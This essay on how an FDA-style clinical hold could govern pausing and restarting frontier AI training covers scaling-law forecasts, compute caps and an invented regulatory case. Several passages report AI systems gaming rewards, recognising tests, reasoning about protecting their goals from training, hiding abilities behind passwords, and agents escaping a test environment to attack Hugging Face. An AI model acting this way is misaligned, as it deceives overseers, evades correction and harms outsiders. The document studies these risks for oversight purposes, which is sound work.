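The delay could still be worthwhile. If security improves before the new weights exist, a thief is less likely to steal them, whether or not the model arrives on time. Six weeks of alignment work could also prevent a fault that would be hard to remove later. The AI Futures estimate measures how much later the danger arrives, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to be better prepared for it. Judging the delay by that purpose requires evidence about the company's security and alignment, which the estimate does not provide.

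The 14-day waiting period may slow progress more, because it affects the research itself. Developers increasingly use their newest models to design the next ones. According to Lifland, if Anthropic kept to this rule while AI research became automated, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. A longer wait has a limited effect because researchers can carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts come from a single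 model of a process nobody has observed, so their exact figures deserve little confidence. The general point that a pause achieves less when similar work continues alongside it is more robust.

Some critics consider the measures far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop rather than slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Fourteen days for each generation would total 84 days.

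Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits of AI. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The disagreement depends largely on how much time safety research needs. If a few more months would make a large difference, an American slowdown might provide them. Lifland thinks the research will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so only an international agreement could provide enough time.

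### Who could order a halt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, including during training, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A later California law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek fines under the law, but no agency gains the power to approve or halt a training run. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on disclosure.

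The European Union's AI Act is stronger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, the strictest of which normally apply above 10²⁵ FLOP. It can demand information, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. But the act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission can keep a dangerous model from European customers more easily than it can stop the training run that produces it. Keeping a model off the market protects against misuse by the public, but much less against theft of the weights or harm from a model that a company uses only internally.

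The main new federal measure in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that leading companies made in September 2026. According to Amodei, the accord encourages steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Such an evaluator might discover that a developer had resumed training too soon, but a voluntary accord does not let anyone order the developer to stop.

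The commentator Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. If so, officials can act quickly against models on the market when they want to. A pause in training would be harder to verify, because officials would need access to private data centers to know whether a run had stopped, whereas customers notice at once when a model disappears.

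Amodei wants Congress to let the government block commercial releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. In his essay, he asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. FDA's hold rule, which requires written reasons and sets deadlines, is an example of such a process, though FDA's secrecy about hold letters would be worth avoiding.

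Lifland's group supports giving the government this power, but expects disputes over its use because the science of AI risk assessment is still immature. The two sides also disagree about what should slow development. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A developer could then resume by showing that its protections matched the model's capabilities. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A regulator could enforce the cap without judging each developer's safety case, though it would still need a reason to raise the cap.

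## Whether a smaller training run shows what a larger one will do

A low dose of a drug helps predict the effects of a higher one when harm rises with the dose along a known curve, as it did with islatravir. A staged restart of AI training needs a similar curve, with training compute in place of the dose. Researchers have a good curve for how well a model predicts text, but their curves for particular skills are less reliable. Much of a modern model's ability also comes from work done after pretraining, the stage these curves describe.

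### Scaling laws

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how researchers score these predictions. For example, they give the model the words "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The average over many tokens is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model with a loss of 2.1 typically gives the right token a probability of about 12%, compared with about 17% at a loss of 1.8.

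Loss falls smoothly as models grow and train on more text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common formula for this, which in simpler letters is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and researchers estimate the other values from experiments. E is a floor that no amount of training can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D. If a developer splits its compute between size and data in the best way, the formula becomes

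L = E + K/Cˢ, where s = ab/(a + b)

Suppose, using invented values, that a and b are both 0.3, so s is 0.15, and that the floor is 1.70. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes 29% of the loss above the floor. The last column of the table shows a second curve that passes through the same first two results but has a floor of 1.60.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss if the floor is 1.70 | Loss if the floor is 1.60 |
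|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.100 | 2.100 |
| 10²³ | 1.983 | 1.983 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.900 | 1.894 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.842 | 1.825 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.800 | 1.772 |

A developer that has finished only the two smallest runs cannot tell which curve is right. This hardly matters for the next run, where the forecasts differ by about 0.007. At 10²⁶ FLOP they differ by 0.028, and closing that gap on the first curve would take about nine times as much compute.

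Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem with real models. They fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, and the curves predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model well. For still larger models, curves from separate sets of runs diverged, mainly because they implied different values for the lowest achievable loss.

Small models are also very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. The researchers could see no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A single small run is therefore poor evidence about a large one, and a regulator would need a series of carefully tuned runs.

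### From loss to skills

A regulator cannot tell from a model's average loss whether it can break into a computer system, because a skill can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the model completes each one with probability q. The chance that the whole attack works is q¹⁰, which is 0.1% when q is 0.5, 3% when q is 0.7 and 35% when q is 0.9. Someone who tests only complete attacks would see almost no successes for a long time and then a jump.

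In 2022 researchers described many such jumps as "emergent" abilities, absent in small models and present in large ones. Critics replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring could produce the jumps. Later work found that some jumps may be real changes that happen once loss falls below a certain level, so *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) allows for both possibilities. It is now more useful to ask how large the errors are when researchers forecast a skill.

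Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They found that accuracy, Q, follows a simple curve:

−ln Q = A/Cᵃ

On this curve, a model family that scores 20% at one level of compute and 40% with ten times as much should score about 59% after another tenfold increase. The researchers fitted the curve to their smaller runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school math problems.

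The forecasts are good, but the researchers fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points better than random guessing, because weaker results were too noisy. The method therefore works only once a skill has begun to appear, and it can't predict hacking ability if every small model scores zero on the hacking test. The researchers' largest run also used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of the compute in today's largest runs.

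OpenAI made a forecast for GPT-4 across a much larger gap in compute, predicting its average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The average improved smoothly, but larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems. Performance on programming problems is also easier to forecast than performance on many other tasks. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

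Loss is a better guide to a model's skills when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with equal loss then have about equal skills, even if they differ in size or design. This no longer holds when the data change. That is a problem for a restart because a developer might be allowed to resume only after removing dangerous material, such as instructions for making viruses, from the training data. Its earlier small runs would then be a poor guide to the new run, much as the old tanezumab trials were a poor comparison for the new ones.

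### The best case for small steps

A staged restart could use a series of short-range forecasts instead of one that spans a factor of a thousand. If each step used five times as much compute as the last, every forecast would stay within the range of increase that Krajewski and colleagues tested. Three steps would take a developer from 10²⁴ FLOP past 10²⁶. The developer could commit to a forecast before each step, as Salvador proposed for licensing, and the result would show whether the curve still held. If a forecast failed, the surprising model would be only one step larger than one the developer had already examined.

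Developers can also look for partial success. In the ten-step attack, evaluators can easily measure a rise in q from 0.5 to 0.7 by testing each step separately, even though the complete attack still almost always fails. This would give an early warning, as the blood tests did for venetoclax.

Small runs can also be repeated because they use relatively little compute. Lourie and colleagues calculate that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million parameters each. A training run doesn't expose people to harm the way a drug dose does, as long as the model stays contained.

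This is a good argument for trusting the next forecast when only compute changes, but it is much weaker if the developer also changes its methods between steps, as developers constantly do.

### Why a fixed compute cap loosens

As Salvador acknowledged, a compute cap weakens as training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4.5 is at 2.09 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65, a difference of 0.56. They then related capability to training compute, F:

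capability = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b rises as methods improve. The researchers estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same capability a year later with ln F reduced by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which is about a sixth of the compute.

The formula also shows what a fixed cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would buy as methods improve:

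| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent compute after one year | Equivalent compute after two years | Rise in capability after one year | Rise after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 9-fold | 9 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.37 | 0.74 |

At the sixfold rate, a developer that stayed within the cap would gain slightly more in two years than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To keep capability constant over those two years, a regulator would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The original cap would still slow development, since leading models gained about 0.55 a year while their compute was also growing.

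The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, because the three Llama families imply quite different values of k. Other estimates are mostly lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three that fall between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a rate of about 3-fold a year means that a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. Even at the lower estimated rates, a fixed cap would become much weaker within a few years.

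Better methods might loosen a very low compute cap more slowly than a higher one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better methods may have raised efficiency only 20-fold (about 1.3-fold a year), far less than an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold (about 2.7-fold a year). Many improvements evidently help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that if much progress depends on ever larger runs, it might slow considerably once compute stopped growing.

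That would help a cap work, but it would make small runs a less reliable guide to large ones. A developer could test a new method on a small model, see little benefit, and then find that it greatly improves a large one.

These rates are different from the fall in price. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That cost also falls when chips get cheaper or competition pushes down prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove those two effects and found an efficiency gain of about 3-fold a year. A regulator that cut a compute cap 13-fold every year would probably be lowering it faster than efficiency improves, which would make the cap stricter over time.

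### A limit on loss instead of compute

A limit on loss would not loosen in the same way, because better pretraining methods lower the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards and published the company's own record. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes how such limits might work. Developers would agree on a series of limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross the next one until they had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

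OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a paper for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They found that loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

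The cause of the acceleration is unclear. OpenAI may have found much better methods, or it may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research all at once, which would make the acceleration partly a one-off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, but doubts it.

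OpenAI's chart shows loss by date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders cannot tell whether the recent models departed from the old scaling law or simply used far more compute, so they cannot tell whether small runs could have predicted their loss. Extending a trend over time is risky, since a forecast based on 2022 to 2025 would have badly underestimated progress in 2026.

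Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two indexes of capability showed no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that this is because some models make better use of a longer answer than others.

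### Gains after pretraining

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o3 is 0.74 above GPT-4o. By their formula, a developer would have needed about 80 times as much training compute to get that gain from scale alone. The estimate ranges from 40 to almost 500 times, depending on which family of Llama models is used to set k in the formula.

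*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after pretraining add a further 3-fold gain in efficiency each year. Combined with a yearly 3-fold gain in pretraining efficiency, this would make a fixed amount of compute worth 81 times as much after two years. Multiplying Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure in the same way would count many of these gains twice, because they tested finished models.

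A dangerous skill can improve without any new pretraining. The Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company said the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvements came from later training, according to 钛媒体's *实测GLM-5.3*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete cyberattacks without human help. GLM-5.2 may already have had some of this ability. Still, a regulator that reviewed only pretraining runs would have had no new run to review.

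Reinforcement learning also seems harder to forecast. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well AI models could predict the course of 232 training runs from a public repository. On the study's measure of relative error, three models scored 0.96 to 1.04 on reinforcement-learning runs and 0.55 to 0.64 on other kinds of later training. Even the best smooth curve, fitted after the results were known, matched the reinforcement-learning runs less closely than the others. Most of the runs were hobbyists' and researchers' projects, and a leading developer may be able to forecast its own runs better.

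Users can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing power for each task. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 99.4%. Krajewski and colleagues found that the benefit of repeated attempts at programming problems is predictable and grows with training compute. Evaluators who allow each small model only one attempt could therefore miss much of what a larger model would do in 100 attempts.

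Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which combine reinforcement learning with more computing at the time of use, brought a one-off jump in capability and a trend two to three times faster than before. The evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. A fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024, just before these models appeared, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

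Nomlabofusp's first dose groups similarly gave little sign of the later allergic reactions. A small run is informative only if it goes through the same later training as the large one and evaluators test it with as much computing power and as many tools as its users will have. A cap on pretraining might also make later training more important. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that developers under such a cap would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

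### Whether a model's test results can be trusted

An AI model may behave differently during an evaluation, unlike a patient's liver during a blood test. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in METR's *Notes*, had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests, which measure how a model chooses to behave, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because a situation looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

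If a model can recognize a test, there is less reason to trust a good result, although this ability does not prove that the model behaves better when tested. The model could pass every alignment test at a review step and then act differently in real use.

Some models' written reasoning also covers how training will change them. Højmark and Newman's (2026) report for the safety lab Apollo Research, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3's reasoning occasionally did this without prompting. In some cases, the model reasoned that if it did something wrong now, training might make it more likely to do so again. The goals it was trying to protect seemed to be ones its developers wanted. The worry is that a model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well throughout training to keep those goals intact.

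OpenAI found similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning, including requests to leave certain outputs out of training. Anthropic also described an episode in which a Claude model considered giving the expected answer to avoid being changed by training. Anthropic did not judge the episode to be misaligned, but it built a test for models that try to protect their goals from training.

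These findings weaken the case for small steps more than a simple forecasting error would. A small model that cannot recognize a test may show its usual behavior, while a larger one trained in the same way may recognize the test and change its behavior. Both could score equally well, but the larger model's score would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests, and fitting a curve to the scores would not reveal the difference.

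Højmark and Newman therefore recommend studying models throughout training, not only at the final checkpoint. Their best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning developed during reinforcement learning. If so, reviewers might be able to see it emerge in what the model wrote during that stage, but only if the developer kept those records and let reviewers read them, not just the test scores.

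## A staged restart of AI training, worked through and tested

A regulator restarting a halted training run would have to rely on imperfect forecasts and tests that the model might detect. It would also have few rules to follow. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. None of the 40 specifies who may authorize a return to service, or on what evidence. FDA's hold procedure specifies both for drug trials, and a hypothetical case can show how its steps might work for AI.

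Suppose a US developer called Brannock plans a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and Congress has given a new regulator, the Office, power over runs of this size. All names, dates and figures in this case are invented.

### The halt order

Brannock starts training on March 1, 2027, at 10²⁵ FLOP a day, so the run should take 100 days. On March 11 it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP and pauses for a scheduled capability evaluation. Evaluators give the checkpoint 60 attempts to break into a simulated company network. Brannock had forecast a success rate of 4%, and the Office had set a limit of 10%. The checkpoint succeeds 12 times, or 20%. Luck is unlikely to explain the excess, because 12 successes in 60 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 32%.

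On March 16 the Office issues this order:

> Brannock must not train this model beyond the checkpoint saved at 10²⁶ FLOP. The ban covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and any other change to the model's weights. Brannock must not use the checkpoint to write code, produce training data or do research for other models. Brannock may test the checkpoint on isolated computers, improve its own security and keep serving its existing models. Brannock is under this order because the checkpoint broke into a simulated network in 20% of attempts, and the limit is 10%.

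The second and third sentences are there because Brannock could make the model more dangerous, or put it to dangerous use, without more pretraining. Companies' own promises to pause tend to be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Meta's policy at 50% on this point, and recommended more detail on how development would stop and how the company would contain the model in the meantime.

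Like FDA, the Office has 30 days to explain itself in full. Its letter of April 9 lists four deficiencies:

1. Brannock has not explained why its forecast was wrong.
2. Its security plan assumes a model that cannot carry out a complete attack.
3. Only one barrier separates its test computers from the internet.
4. It has no rule for stopping the run between scheduled evaluations.

### The complete response

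Brannock replies on May 21 and blames the forecasting error on a collection of security reports it had added to the training data. To check this, it trained two small models with 10²⁴ FLOP each, one with the reports and one without. The model trained with the reports completed more of the individual steps in an attack. Brannock will leave the reports out of the remaining data.

The model will probably still get better at hacking as it grows, so Brannock doesn't promise to bring the success rate back below 10%. Instead, it offers a new forecast for each stage of the restart and protections suited to a model that can hack. Fewer employees will have access to the weights, and a second barrier will surround the test computers. An automatic test will run every two days and stop training if the success rate is more than 5 percentage points above the forecast.

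That rule needs a much larger test than the first one. With 60 attempts, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the test could easily miss a 5-point excess or stop the run needlessly. With 1,000 attempts, the margin is under 3 points.

The response addresses all four deficiencies, so it is complete, and the Office has until June 20 to decide. It has the same three options as FDA:

- Continue the halt. "Two small models cannot show what caused a jump at 10²⁶ FLOP. Brannock must repeat the comparison at several sizes."
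- Allow a restricted restart. "Brannock may train to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the new protections. It may go no further until the Office has reviewed the results and agreed in writing."
- Lift the halt. "Brannock may finish the run under its amended plan."

The Office chooses the second reply. The first would be reasonable, because single small runs are unreliable. The third would make sense if the 20% turned out to be a mistake, for instance because someone had left a password in the simulated network.

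### Four stages and 228 days

| Stage | Total compute at the end (FLOP) | Forecast success rate | Days of training | Longest wait for a reply beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 23% | 10 | 30 days |
| 2 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 27% | 20 | 30 days |
| 3 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 31% | 40 | 30 days |
| 4 | 10²⁷ | 32% | 20 | 30 days |

The Office can take up to 120 days to send its four replies, which is longer than the 90 days of training that remain. Suppose it uses all 120, and Brannock needs 14 days after each of the first three stages to test the model and write its report. The run then ends on January 28, 2028, instead of June 14, 2027. Of the 228 days of delay, Brannock spends 120 waiting for replies, 66 on the first letter and response, and 42 preparing the later reports.

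This timetable has two flaws. Stage 3 has 40 days of training without a review, so safety during that stage depends on the automatic tests. The last review can delay the run by a month before an increase that should raise the success rate by only one point. Three equal steps, to about 2.2, 4.6 and 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would save one review and up to 44 days, though the last step would then take 54 days.

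The Office must also control changes in method. If training efficiency triples every year, as several estimates suggest, it roughly doubles in 228 days. A run finished with the methods of January 2028 could then match one of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the original methods. The compute cap must therefore come with a fixed training plan, which Brannock can change only by amendment, as a drug sponsor does with its protocol.

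### FDA's conditions and their AI counterparts

| FDA condition | Nearest AI counterpart | How it applies to Brannock |
|---|---|---|
| Dose cap | Compute cap | No training beyond 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in stage 1 |
| Lower starting dose | Return to an earlier checkpoint | If the security reports did the damage, training resumes from a checkpoint saved before Brannock added them |
| Enrollment limit | Limit on copies of the model | No more copies run at once than the tests require |
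| Patient group | Restricted users | Only named evaluators and security staff may use the model |
| Monitoring | Added evaluations | A hacking test every two days |
| Stopping rule | Automatic halt | Training stops if the success rate is more than 5 points above the forecast |
| Review step | Written permission before each stage | The Office reviews the results at 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Developers already use several of these on themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model had begun to game its rewards. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned to do this, and changed the tasks so that it would not learn it again. Doctors can stop a drug, but they can't return a patient's joints to the state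 they were in three days earlier.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, and every repaired task had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. After security incidents in July, it paused its riskier tasks for several weeks and then resumed most of them, while some waited for manual review or a better monitor. This was a small-scale staged restart, but Anthropic set the conditions and judged the results itself.

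OpenAI has an automatic stopping rule. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

The Office should require results before each stage, because promises to supply them later are less reliable. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

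### Risks to people who never agreed to them

Most of the risk in a drug trial falls on patients who agreed to take the drug, whereas an escaped or stolen model could harm anyone. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug generally sits on a shelf and poses little risk, while an unreleased AI model is worth stealing.

Testing a model can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, according to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (models that can use tools and act on their own) escaped from a test environment. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from. That month Anthropic also reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during evaluations, because an outside tester's environment was mistakenly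 connected to the internet.

These incidents expose a weakness in the restart plan, because every review calls for more hacking tests, often on a model with its safeguards reduced. These tests can harm outsiders, whereas a blood test in a drug trial carries almost no risk, and none to anyone but the patient. The Office should therefore inspect the test computers before stage 1. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers would be a good start. They require isolated computers, normally with no internet access, and a monitor that ends the test if the model goes beyond its permitted targets. Before the test begins, testers should also have the model look for ways to escape the test computers, under close supervision.

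Better containment reduces the risk, but the people exposed to it still haven't consented. Nobody can ask everyone in the world, so the nearest substitute may be for elected legislators to decide publicly how much risk is acceptable. They would also have to consider the people harmed by delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a leading model could slow progress across the economy, including in medical research. Those who would have benefited haven't agreed to the delay either. But irreversible harms should count for more, because a 228-day delay postpones most of these benefits, while a stolen copy of the weights can't be recovered.

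### Where the power to halt would come from

FDA's legal power to hold a trial comes from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs, and Congress would have to create a similar ban for AI models. Such a ban also matters for compliance, as the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) explains. A drug company has a strong motive to comply because it can't sell its product without approval, whereas a rich technology company can treat fines as a routine expense.

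Even a ban on sales might not be enough for AI, because Brannock could profit from an unapproved model by using it internally. *Certified Safe* ranks such unauthorized use among the hardest problems for any licensing system. Access to advanced chips, the incentive Belfield favors, would give the Office some power over Brannock's next run, but Brannock already has the chips for the current one. Perez describes a proposal for chips that would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorization. This would cover the chips Brannock already has, if manufacturers had built in the mechanism from the start.

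The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, much faster than an FDA appeal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill would probably not cover Brannock's case, because a bad test result is only a warning that an incident might happen. Perez notes that the bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming.

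The government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows the trouble with unwritten conditions. Officials used export controls to restrict two models, and access returned in stages after the company built a filter against a known way of evading its safeguards. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says nobody knows what made the models too dangerous or what made them safe enough to return. It warns that officials could use such powers to punish companies they dislike. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval, but prefers it to this improvised version because it has technical grounds and due process. Brannock's order meets some of these concerns because it specifies the test, the result and the limit. But the Office would have to publish the order, and FDA does not publish its hold letters.

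### Competitors at home and abroad

During a 228-day delay, a competitor could train a similar model, and that model could harm the same people Brannock's halt is meant to protect. The equivalent problem is less serious for drugs, because a rival's trial doesn't put Halden's patients in danger.

In the United States, the Office could give the same test to every model that reaches 10²⁶ FLOP and halt any that exceed the limit. Secret runs of this size should be fairly easy to detect, according to *Certified Safe*.

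Foreign competitors are harder to deal with, and *Certified Safe* treats the possible loss of the American lead as a serious obstacle. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide limit on training compute. Belfield suggests that countries without approved AI rules should not be able to import the most advanced chips. Neither arrangement exists, so for now a US halt would restrain only US developers.

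A halt could still be worthwhile if the American lead is longer than the delay. Some of the restart conditions might help preserve that lead. Stealing Brannock's weights would be the fastest way for a foreign rival to catch up, and the conditions require Brannock to protect them better. The case for a halt is weakest when a foreign developer is only weeks behind and can produce an equally dangerous model without stealing anything.

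### Whether the Office could judge a response in 30 days

Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The Office would need far fewer people. Belfield expects that only 5 to 10 companies will be able to afford the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, which makes at most 20 runs a year. If the Office halted one in ten, which is about FDA's rate for new INDs, and each restart needed four reviews, it would handle eight reviews a year. If each review took 10 people 21 working days of full-time work, the Office would need about eight full-time reviewers. Even if it halted all 20 runs, it would need only about 76.

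Finding people with the right skills is a bigger problem, because they could earn much more at the companies they would review. Even with such experts, Anthropic was creating reinforcement-learning tasks faster than it could check them by the spring of 2026, and its reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. An outside office with less access and a 30-day deadline would probably do worse.

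Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares government to Treebeard, a Tolkien character who takes a whole day to say hello. The Office could best avoid such delays by starting its review early. If its staff could read training records and test results as Brannock produced them, they would need the 30 days only to reach a decision. But reviewers who work alongside a company for months may become reluctant to stop it, so people not involved in the run should make the final decision.

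### Evidence from the company under review

FDA also depends on data from sponsors, but it has more ways to check that data. Carpenter and Ezell explain that the agency follows trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, and that outside scientists and hospitals take part in the trials. An AI developer can run its tests privately, and a regulator might never learn about some of those tests.

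*Certified Safe* compares the danger of cheating to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company installed software in 11 million cars to reduce emissions only during laboratory tests. A developer could similarly train a model to hide an ability unless someone enters a password.

To discourage this, *Certified Safe* suggests that the regulator repeat some of the developer's tests without revealing which ones. Suppose Brannock reports 40 results and has faked 4 of them. If the Office repeats 10 tests at random, it has a 70% chance of including at least one fake. If it repeats 20, the chance is 95%. The Office would need full access to the model and a way to confirm that it was the one Brannock was training.

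Repeating tests does not help if Brannock is honest but its tests are poor. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as the 2026 incidents did. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a developer can accidentally spoil its own evidence. CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If training rewards or penalizes that reasoning, the model may learn to write what its trainers want to see, which would make the reasoning a poor guide to its behavior. Training on material that resembles a test can also make the test misleading.

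The Office would therefore need its own tests, which Brannock had never seen, and records of what the model did during training. It would also need to know who wrote the response and whether an AI system helped. Perez quotes Anthropic's warning that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and might be able to obscure the evidence. If Brannock used the checkpoint to help write the case for resuming that checkpoint's training, the Office should give the case very little weight. The halt order's ban on using the checkpoint for research should be extended to cover this use.

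### Dangerous progress during the halt

*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that an international ban on training above a set amount of compute would also require governments to restrict research that makes AI more capable, since better methods would allow more capable models to be trained within the limit. Brannock's order does not restrict this research, so its researchers may continue it on other models while they wait.

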